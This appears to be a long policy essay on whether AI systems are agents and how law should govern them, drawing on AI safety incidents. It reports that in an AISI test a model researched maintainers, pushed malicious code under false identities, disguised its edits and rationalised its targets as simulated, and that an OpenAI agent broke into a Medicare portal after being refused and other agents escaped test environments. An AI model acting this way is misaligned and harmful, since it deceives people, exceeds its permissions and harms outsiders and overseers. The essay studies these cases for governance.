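In the blog post *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (CRS, 2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi denies that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, or even goals in the sense that a thermostat has one. He argues that telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. On this view, fearing that models will run out of control makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a card catalogue.

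Farrell and Shalizi took the argument further in 2026 with the idea of a coarse-graining, a description that keeps the main features of something complicated and discards the rest. Prices and census categories are both coarse-grainings. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants could build a national grain market only after sorting grain into a few broad grades, which saved buyers from inspecting every load. The grades also let grain elevator owners mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, and farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how.

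They argue that a language model is a coarse-graining of the text it learned from, so one should ask what it leaves out and who benefits from the omission. Statistical models trade worse performance on rare cases for better performance on average, and they may give no warning when a case is rare. The hypothetical symptom-advice service would therefore tend to fail patients with unusual diseases. A government office using a model would still have to choose between aims that have no common measure, such as helping the unemployed immediately and stimulating the economy.

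This extension is stronger than the original argument because it does not depend on denying that language models are agents. Human officials also work from simplified files, and they are still agents.

### Task training and new proofs

The description of a large model as a summary of human text fits pretraining well, but it fits later training less well. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks. The model makes many attempts at, say, repairing a program, an automatic test marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In one common form, the developer maximises

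average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets a price on moving them. The ideal solution has a simple form:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Suppose that one attempt in a million succeeds at first, success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, and β is 0.05. Then exp(1 ÷ 0.05) is about 485 million, and the odds of success rise from one in a million to about 485 to one. Real training falls well short of this, partly because a model can't learn from successes that never occur during training. But the formula shows how training can turn a model's extremely rare behaviour into its normal behaviour.

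The formula partly supports both sides. The result is still a probability distribution over text, and an attempt that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. CRS anticipates part of this in a footnote, saying that one can deliberately "tilt" a model away from its training text and that learning from human ratings already does so to some extent. However, once training selects text for what it achieves, it is hard to maintain that the model has less of a goal than a thermostat, because goal-directed behaviour mostly means selecting by results and trying again after failure.

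A mathematical result from 2026 challenges the premise about truth. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Nobody had written this proof before, so the model was not looking it up.

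A defender of the cultural-technology view has two decent replies. First, human mathematicians supplied the concepts and earlier results, and Alpöge guided the approach until, in words that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Second, the proof checker, not the model, separated valid steps from invalid ones.

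The reply about the checker is correct, and it shows why the premise matters less than it seemed to in 2025. Even if a model has no conception of truth, it can be part of a system that reliably tells valid proofs from invalid ones, but only where a checker exists. The symptom-advice service has nothing comparable to Lean, so invented facts are still a concern for its users.

### The bare model and the agentic system

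Farrell and colleagues write about "large models" and contrast them with "more agentive systems" such as some robots. They allow that an artificial system could one day have the capacities of an intelligent agent. So their argument mainly concerns the model by itself. An agentic system, which also has tools and stored notes, comes closer to doing what they say agents do.

The coding agent perceives and acts, since it reads error messages and changes files. During a job, it also builds an account of how the customer's software works and revises that account when a test fails. However, the account disappears when the job ends unless other software saves it. The system also sets itself intermediate goals, such as finding which file causes a crash. But a person normally sets the final goal, and in this respect the system falls furthest short of the agents that Farrell and colleagues describe.

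AISI's incident and the experiments that followed it suggest that the agency lies partly in the model itself and not only in the added software.

### What happened in AISI's test

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the task and reached the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5.

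In the most serious run, the model researched the people who maintained an open-source project, submitted a harmful change to the code, and used false identities to argue for it. When someone challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look innocent. It sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. It also left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same puzzle, and later runs found and used them. A human maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

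AISI's own choices contributed to this. To measure the most the models could do, it had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to conclude that it could not solve the puzzle by legitimate means, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But these mistakes only partly explain the behavior, because in other runs the model had the instructions it needed to solve the puzzle properly and still went outside it.

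In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if AISI had invented them. One innocent explanation is that the model mistook a real maintainer for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the episode. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the work so far into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise, and let the model continue with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

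After about four pieces of evidence were added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still attacked in every sample, even with all sixteen additions. When a section of the summary included an instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people, though this finding depended somewhat on the wording of the question.

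Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. It often pointed to a file of instructions for AI coding tools in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. The inference is invalid because human programmers who use such tools keep the same kind of file. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could therefore continue. Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

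### How the other models behaved

The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated security puzzles and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined the reasons the models gave when they stopped before doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
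| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two zeros at the bottom, GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. The model mostly stopped because it could not see how to carry out an attack, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might find a way. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to OpenAI's later models.

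Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked. They were also much more likely to write that they might be in a test of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI's researchers are more cautious than that, and say only that they cannot confidently credit the training.

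GPT-6 Astra's result has the opposite problem. Its 32% may exaggerate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It still broke the limits of the task, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would do so if the victims were real, which a regulator would want to know.

### What each side can infer

People who call these systems agents have good evidence of goal-directed behaviour. Mythos 5 kept looking for new approaches when earlier ones were blocked, and it deceived people without being told to. Changing the facts in its summary did not divert it.

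Those who see language models as cultural technologies can also explain some of this. Security puzzles are a genre in which the designer has usually planted the targets. A model trained on many write-ups of such puzzles may keep producing text in which the next target is also planted, while a direct question about harm prompts a different kind of text. That would explain the gap between the model's answers and its actions at least as well as a deceitful mind would.

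It does not explain the differences between models. All eight faced the same scenarios with the same kind of tools, and all had presumably learned from many of the same write-ups, yet their rates ranged from 0% to 60%. The tools made the attacks possible, but something in each model's training affected whether it would attempt them. The bare model is therefore not a neutral component, and supporters of model-level rules use this in their argument.

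The evidence that the model has its own beliefs and aims is much weaker. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and dishonesty normally requires saying something one doesn't believe. But Mythos 5 gave one account of the maintainer when asked and acted on another, so it is hard to say which account it believed, if either. The researchers also did not report any aim beyond completing the task. Most of this evidence is the models' written reasoning and answers, which the researchers admit they do not know how to verify.

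We cannot infer from this incident how often such behaviour occurs elsewhere. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. It concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries, which is sound advice whether or not the model has a mind.

### AI systems as actors in society

Some scholars think the debate about minds has distracted lawmakers from a simpler reason to treat AI systems as actors. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that policy has fallen into an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers regard AI as a product, a platform or a kind of infrastructure, and each comparison brings rules that conflict with the others. They would instead count certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises.

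They mean this as a claim about function, not about consciousness or moral status. By their test, something is an actor when others have to organise their behaviour around it, have to treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They say that when a fraud-detection system flags a payment and the bank freezes the account, the bank is responding to another actor's decision.

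Markets fail this test because a market has no clear boundary and nobody can trace a particular decision to it. An AI system has identifiable components and produces particular outputs that people can contest. This difference seems to answer only part of the argument by Farrell and colleagues, who compare large models to bureaucracies as well as markets. *The Digital Gorilla* counts the state as an actor, so the same thing can evidently be both a social technology and an actor. Both papers start from the observation that these systems combine information from vast numbers of people.

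A more basic problem is that the test is too broad. Drivers organise their behaviour around a traffic light, treat red as an instruction and cannot override it, but few people would call the light an actor. The test seems to detect dependence more than agency. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues expect an AI actor, among other things, to be hard for institutions to remove or replace, which is close to what Star and Ruhleder meant by infrastructure.

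It can also be hard to say what counts as one actor. If a hundred symptom-advice services use one model with different instructions, there might be one actor, a hundred, or one for every conversation. Calling the fraud detector an actor may also draw attention away from the bank, which bought it and decided that a flag should freeze an account. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would answer that their approach reveals power that the law now overlooks. That is true in some cases, particularly where software acts faster than any employee could review it. Still, a legislator could require the bank to explain and correct its freezes without treating the software as an actor alongside the state.

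### The comparison with corporations

*The Digital Gorilla* is more convincing about corporations. Courts let companies own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued without first settling on a theory of the corporate mind. People were already dealing with companies as units, and courts found it practical to do the same. The law has also held corporations responsible for what they do, even though, in a remark usually credited to the English judge Lord Thurlow, a corporation has neither a body to punish nor a soul to condemn.

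This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a system without beliefs cannot be an agent for any legal purpose. Farrell and colleagues themselves mention that companies have a kind of legal personhood. Even if every premise of their argument is true, a legislature can still treat an agentic system as a unit when writing rules about permissions or records.

Corporate responsibility works through features that a language model lacks. A company has money, so it can be fined. It has directors who can carry out a court order and, in some cases, go to prison if they refuse. It also lasts, so a penalty this year can influence its conduct next year. A language model owns nothing and has no directors. It may run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer will probably retire it within a year or two. A legislature could attach a fund or an insurance policy to an agentic system, but a developer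 or deployer would have to pay for it, and any deterrent effect would fall on them.

Training could be considered a kind of punishment, since it makes unwanted behaviour less likely. But the developer decides whether to retrain a model and what to train it for, so a court that wanted a model retrained would have to order the developer to do it. Instructing the model directly is useful but less dependable. An instruction not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 samples, compared with none without the instruction, but no court would accept that rate as compliance.

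The critic Eryk Salvaggio reaches a similar conclusion in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026). The paper takes up the older description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which reproduce likely patterns from their training text, and calls agentic systems a "stochastic flock". Salvaggio accepts that these systems write code and keep rewriting it until it works, but objects that they cannot be accountable and that their errors accumulate unnoticed until someone is harmed, such as a retiree wrongly denied benefits. Joining several models together makes the source of an error harder to trace, without adding anyone to whom the retiree could complain.

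Penalizing Mythos 5 after the July incident would have achieved nothing. AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began building monitoring that could stop a run in progress. GitHub, which hosted the software project, helped remove what the model had left there. Anthropic, the only company that could retrain the model, investigated why it behaved as it did.

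## What governing AI systems as agents would require

Since punishing a language model achieves nothing, a law that treats agentic systems as agents has to target the people and companies around them or the way developers build them. Agency law already covers people who act on behalf of others, and some of its rules apply quite well to software. Other proposals would place legal duties on the systems' own conduct, limit how independently they may act, or build shared tools for tracing what they did.

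### The law of principal and agent

A legal agent has to agree to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and software does not qualify in the United States. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American agency law, a program is an instrument of whoever uses it. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt still finds agency law useful because lawyers and economists have long studied what goes wrong when one party delegates to another. Kolt concentrates on problems of information, authority and loyalty.

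The information problem arises when an agent has information that its user lacks. Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to buy a washing machine for under £500, and it buys one for £650 because the cheaper ones are out of stock. The agent has read a hundred listings, but the buyer has seen only a confirmation email and cannot easily tell whether the cheaper machines were unavailable.

The law distinguishes actual authority, which the principal (here, the buyer) agreed to give, from apparent authority, which the shop could reasonably infer from the principal's own behaviour. The system had no actual authority to spend £650. But if the buyer had let it spend similar amounts at the same shop for months, the shop could argue that the system had apparent authority, and the buyer might have to pay.

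A human agent also owes the principal loyalty and may not take a secret commission. The shopping agent cannot collect a commission itself, but its developer can, and may have trained it to prefer shops that pay one. The buyer's interests then conflict with those of a company the buyer may never have heard of.

A legislature could turn these ideas into rules. Deployers would have to record what the user authorised, make the system ask before exceeding that authority, keep a log the user can read, and disclose payments that might affect the system's choices. Users would have to honour purchases that a seller reasonably took to be authorised.

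Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will be enough for AI systems. A principal can pay a human agent by results, supervise the work or go to court, but an AI system is not paid, works faster than anyone can follow, and may pass parts of the job to other systems. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure that would make agents' actions visible, make somebody liable for them, and take account of people other than the user. Agency law is weakest on this last point, because it mostly concerns the principal and those who choose to deal with the agent.

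### Legal duties on the system's conduct

An AI agent's loyalty to its principal becomes dangerous when the principal wants something illegal. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter warn of "AI henchmen", systems that carry out illegal orders as readily as legal ones. Soldiers, clerks and accountants sometimes refuse such orders, and a government that replaced them with perfectly obedient software would remove that check on its power.

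O'Keefe and colleagues propose that in high-stakes settings, above all in government, developers should design agents to refuse actions that violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The law would impose these duties directly on the AI system, which it can do without giving the system any rights. They think language models can read a statute and reason about it, so statutes no longer need to be translated into computer code, as earlier scholars had imagined.

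If a minister told a benefits system to stop payments to everyone who had signed a petition, a law-following system would refuse. If the minister told it to apply a stricter reading of "available for work", lawyers might disagree about whether that was legal. The system would be useless if it refused whenever a lawyer could object, but if it settled every doubt in the minister's favour, it would come close to doing whatever the minister wanted. Requiring it to follow only core laws would avoid some of these cases, but somebody would still have to decide how sure the system must be before it refuses.

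Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended, and it is unclear whether an AI system intends anything. In 2024, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggested avoiding this problem by judging AI systems against objective standards of behaviour and holding the people and companies that use them responsible.

In practice, the duty would work as a standard for developers and deployers. A government could refuse to use an agent until its developer had shown that it reliably turns down illegal orders. To check this, a regulator would have to test what the system does when breaking the law is the easiest way to finish a job. Testing its knowledge of the law would not be enough. In AISI's replay of the July incident, Mythos 5 usually recognised that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it attacked anyway.

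### Limits on agency itself

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would have regulators measure how agentic a system is and set limits on it. They treat agency as separate from intelligence, so a very capable system could have little of it. It has three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from one task to the next.
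- Independent operation: how far it proceeds without checking with a person.
- Goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal, by changing its approach, when something blocks it.

They would take the measurements inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a "probe" is a simple formula that researchers fit to detect one pattern in them. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues showed that probes could find a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and that researchers could change the estimate by altering the activations. Boddy and Joseph propose to do the same for each dimension of agency. In the simplest case,

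reading = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations and w and b come from fitting the probe. To turn a dimension down, software adds a multiple α of some direction v to the activations. The reading then changes by α(w · v). If the reading for persistence is 0.8, the legal limit is 0.2 and w · v is 0.3, the software needs an α of −2. It would keep adjusting α while the system works. Boddy and Joseph call this control an "agency slider".

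Regulators could require tests of how agentic a system is before its release, set lower limits for sensitive industries, or ban systems above an absolute ceiling. Insurers could charge higher premiums for more agentic systems.

Nobody has yet validated this proposal, as Boddy and Joseph acknowledge. Software that adjusts the activations until a probe shows a legal reading may change the reading more than the system's behaviour. A regulator could check this from outside by giving the system a hundred tasks that need data behind a login and counting how often it stops and asks.

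Another difficulty is that the units may not be comparable across models. Boddy and Joseph define a unit as one standard deviation of the probe's score on a set of test scenarios, and expect the scale to mean the same thing for every model. But a model with consistently high persistence across scenarios has a small standard deviation, so lowering its persistence by one unit might leave it nearly as high as before.

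The proposal also needs to distinguish between kinds of persistence. A coding agent should keep trying when a test fails, but give up when somebody denies it access to a database. A single setting would reduce both kinds of persistence together. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure might combine high persistence with low independence. That makes sense for a system that has to keep the power on, but only if it persists within its permissions.

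### Identity and recourse

Training and sliders act on the system itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such measures to driving lessons and points out that road safety also depends on traffic lights and speed cameras. It defines "agent infrastructure" as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents deal with everyone else.

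This idea differs from treating the model as infrastructure. That debate concerns businesses that depend on a model, and the resulting duties of access and continuity fall mainly on its developer. Chan and colleagues explicitly leave out the cloud computing and memory that an agent needs to run. The two ideas would overlap if every website relied on one company's register of agents, because lawmakers would then have a good reason to regulate that register as a utility.

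Agent infrastructure would do three jobs:

- Attribution: connecting an agent to a person or company, and certifying facts about it, such as which tools it can use.
- Interaction: keeping agents' traffic apart from human traffic, letting a person step in, and helping agents communicate and keep agreements.
- Response: reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions.

Identity binding means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or to one of its actions. The link is usually to an instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history, because two copies of the same model may be working for different people. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only for legal action, much as a number plate lets the police identify a driver when other motorists cannot.

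With identity binding and certification, the shop selling the washing machine could check that the shopping agent acted for a real customer and was authorised to spend up to £500. The £650 sale would not go through, so there would be no later dispute about apparent authority.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people can remove identifying data from a message, and sometimes a watermark too. Agent IDs also have little use until many websites recognise them, whereas a company can benefit from human oversight and the ability to undo actions even if nobody else adopts them. A criminal would not volunteer an ID, so websites might start to turn away unidentified agents. They might then ask human visitors to prove that they are human, which would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy.

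### The Medicare breach, from instruction to remedy

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an agent internally to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. Then it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

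Medicare manages data on more than 27 million people (VicNews, *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?*, 2026), but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, seems to have learned of the breach only from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
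|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

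OpenAI authorised research into medical spending, and Services Australia authorised the public to read the statistics it published. Neither permission covered non-public files, and there is no sign that anyone told the agent to break in. A human researcher would have understood these limits without being told. Agency law describes the problem well, but it would have helped in June only if it had led OpenAI to write and enforce a narrower instruction. Apparent authority does not apply because Services Australia never knowingly dealt with the agent.

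Services Australia could have secured the portal better, but OpenAI had more opportunities to prevent the breach. The official inquiry led by the Prime Minister's department, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, urges agencies to replace old technology and connect fewer systems to the internet. OpenAI, however, controlled the agent's safeguards and its access to the outside world. The failed attempt on the Institute's data came before the breach, and an automatic halt at that point would have prevented it.

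The breach happened in late morning San Francisco time, but OpenAI's staff could not have watched every run. The company found it later through a review of billions of runs. At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 runs, reviewing a billion runs would produce 100,000 false alarms. Lowering the rate to one per million would reduce that to 1,000, which a large company could investigate. In July, a month after the breach, Australia's cyber intelligence agency advised organisations to set explicit limits on agents' autonomy, log their actions and keep a way to halt them (ASD, 2026).

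A law-following agent should also have stopped, because a person who knowingly accesses restricted data without permission commits a crime in Australia. A low persistence setting might have ended the task after the first refusal. However, O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on high-stakes deployment, and OpenAI had not released this agent. Any rule that takes effect only when a product reaches customers would not have covered the breach. Boddy and Joseph's ceiling would also apply during development, but nobody knows where to set it.

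Australian privacy law requires notice of data breaches likely to cause serious harm to individuals, but this incident apparently exposed nobody's records. PM&C's review found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI incidents to be reported within a fixed time.

A rule that gave companies 72 hours from discovery to report a breach would have cut the delay between OpenAI's internal record and its email from at least 29 days to three. The rule would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner, but an identity label might have, if OpenAI had attached one to everything its agents sent and Services Australia had looked for it. The government also caused some of the delay. The review found that the government's procedures suited deliberate attacks and that officials were slow to see this incident's wider importance.

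OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It will not face criminal penalties, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Undoing the agent's actions would have achieved little, because restoring a system does not retrieve copied data.

The simplest measures would probably have changed the outcome most. OpenAI could have limited which outside systems the agent could reach, and stopped the run automatically when the agent tried to get past a refusal. These measures resemble what Chan and colleagues call oversight layers, and they would have worked however the law classified the agent.

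### Whether calling software an agent shifts the blame

Critics of the word "agent" fear that it helps companies avoid responsibility, and the reaction to the Medicare breach gives that fear some support. The Australian government spoke of "a rogue AI agent", and the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes a model that hacked a government "of its own volition". Neither phrase mentions the company that gave the system a task and an internet connection without the usual safeguards.

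The legal effect of treating an AI system as an agent depends on which human relationship a court compares it to. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus against his employer's express orders. The court held that the employer could still be liable because the driver had been doing his job, however badly. If courts treated AI agents like employees, OpenAI could not escape liability by showing that its agent had disobeyed instructions. But people who hire independent contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' wrongs, so a company could use the idea of agency to avoid liability if it persuaded a court to treat its system as a contractor.

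California has blocked the crudest version of that argument. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. They may still contest causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault.

AB 316 therefore removes a defense without creating liability. If Australia sued OpenAI under California law, OpenAI could not argue that its agent had acted on its own, but Australia would still have to prove a loss and negligence or some other wrong. Nor does the law settle who pays when several companies are involved. If a coding agent deletes a customer's records, its deployer can still blame the developer's training, and the developer can blame the permissions the deployer granted.

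Criminal law leaves a wider gap, because it often requires proof of what somebody knew or intended. The Australian offence requires a person who intends to access restricted data and knows that they have no permission. The federal Criminal Code can attribute acts to a company when an "employee, agent or officer" commits them, but "agent" there probably means a person. In this case, a company may escape criminal liability because the law does not recognise its software as an agent, which is the reverse of what the critics fear. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that some experts wanted OpenAI charged anyway. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

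PM&C's review proposed that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a company's model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the conduct. Australia created a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that nobody should be able to escape by arguing that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

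Australia would be the first country with such an offence, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Nobody has drafted it yet, and much will depend on what counts as a reasonable step. The proposal covers only companies that develop models, so a deployer that connected somebody else's model to a hospital's records and left it unsupervised could fall outside it.

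The offence also partly conflicts with another recommendation, which is to protect companies that report incidents promptly. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expected prosecution might search less carefully. A legislature could deal with this by counting a prompt report in the company's favour and making concealment a separate offence.

American officials have also brought their claims against the company. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that an agent had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*). California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over that intrusion and other allegedly unsafe testing. The suit alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped control more than 80 times (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue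 AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). If a court accepts that there were so many escapes, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

### Legal personhood

Some proposals would make AI systems legal persons, able to hold rights and duties. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for the damage they caused. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, much as they use shell companies. The Parliament rejected legal personality for AI in 2020, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising it.

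The most interesting argument for giving AI systems rights is that it could make people safer. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that a capable AI system with its own aims would have little reason to cooperate with people who could switch it off or retrain it at any time. If it could own property, make contracts and sue, it would benefit from peace and have something to lose in a conflict. The argument is coherent, but it assumes that AI systems have lasting aims, and there is little evidence that present systems do. The rights would also be hard to withdraw, since systems that owned property could pay lawyers to defend them.

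Legal personhood for the AI agent would not have helped Australia in June 2026. The government could have sued the agent, but the agent owned nothing, and OpenAI would have had another party to blame.

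## The case that design, deployment and purpose matter most

OpenAI could probably have prevented the Medicare breach without changing its model. Some scholars think most harm from AI is similar, in that it depends mainly on how a company designs a product around a model, who uses the product and what they use it for. They argue that most rules should therefore apply to systems and uses.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They wrote mainly about misuse, in which they included cheating on homework as well as crime. They argued that a model nobody can misuse is as unrealistic as a computer nobody can misuse.

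### The phishing email

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. A typical one mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click on a link, as many legitimate office emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model that writes the email. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a developer would have to prevent its model from writing any emails to stop it from writing phishing emails.

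The example assumes that harm depends on facts the model has no access to, and that the same output can serve good and bad ends. A model that has to decide from the text alone will therefore refuse honest people, help criminals, or do both, whereas defences closer to the victim have more information to use.

Bayes' rule makes this more exact:

odds of phishing after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

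The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if an email is phishing than if it is honest. Suppose one in a thousand requests for an urgent-sounding email comes from a phisher. If phishers and honest users ask in the same words, the ratio is 1, and the request doesn't help distinguish them. Refusing all such requests would turn away 999 honest users for every phisher. An email filter can also examine the link and the sender's address. If that evidence is 5,000 times more likely in a phishing email than in an honest one, the chance of phishing rises from 0.1% to about 83%.

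The developer can also look at an account's whole history. If a phisher is 1.5 times as likely as another user to send each of twenty requests, and the requests are independent evidence, the combined ratio is about 3,300 and the chance that the user is a phisher is about 77%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think it is much easier to detect misuse afterwards than to build safety into the model. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it.

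A developer might instead give the model more information about each user, such as their search history. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, because it breaks the security principle that each component should have only the access it needs, and attackers could steal the data. They prefer email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which security teams developed over decades against human attackers and which work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

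The same is true of disinformation. A propagandist could ask a strictly truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading material on social media had about fifty times the effect of false material.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think developers should train models to refuse to make sexual images of children, because such images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Cullen O'Keefe, who later co-wrote the proposal for law-following AI, wanted a larger role for safety measures in the model. O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had never called model training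 useless, so the two sides differ mostly about whether to look first to the model or to the system and setting around it.

The phishing argument is weaker for agentic systems. If a single agent chooses the victims, writes the emails and builds the fake login page, its model has seen most of the information a filter would need. The 2025 essay points out that an attacker can split the work into innocent-looking steps that only the attacker's own software connects, but many criminals are not that careful. Missing context also doesn't explain the attacks by Mythos 5, which usually recognised the harm when asked.

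### From misuse to policy, and some second thoughts

"AI as Normal Technology," a 2025 essay, turned this argument into a general approach to policy. It argues that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, whose benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it. On this view, regulators are right to concentrate on how AI is used, with exceptions such as transparency duties for developers. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, he objected partly that it did not consider whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings.

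Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that restricting the release of powerful models gains a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind. Hospitals, schools and power companies would have to use those months to fix their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor are encouraged by the example of older software that finds security flaws automatically. It became a core tool for defenders, even though it has outperformed people for years and anyone can download it.

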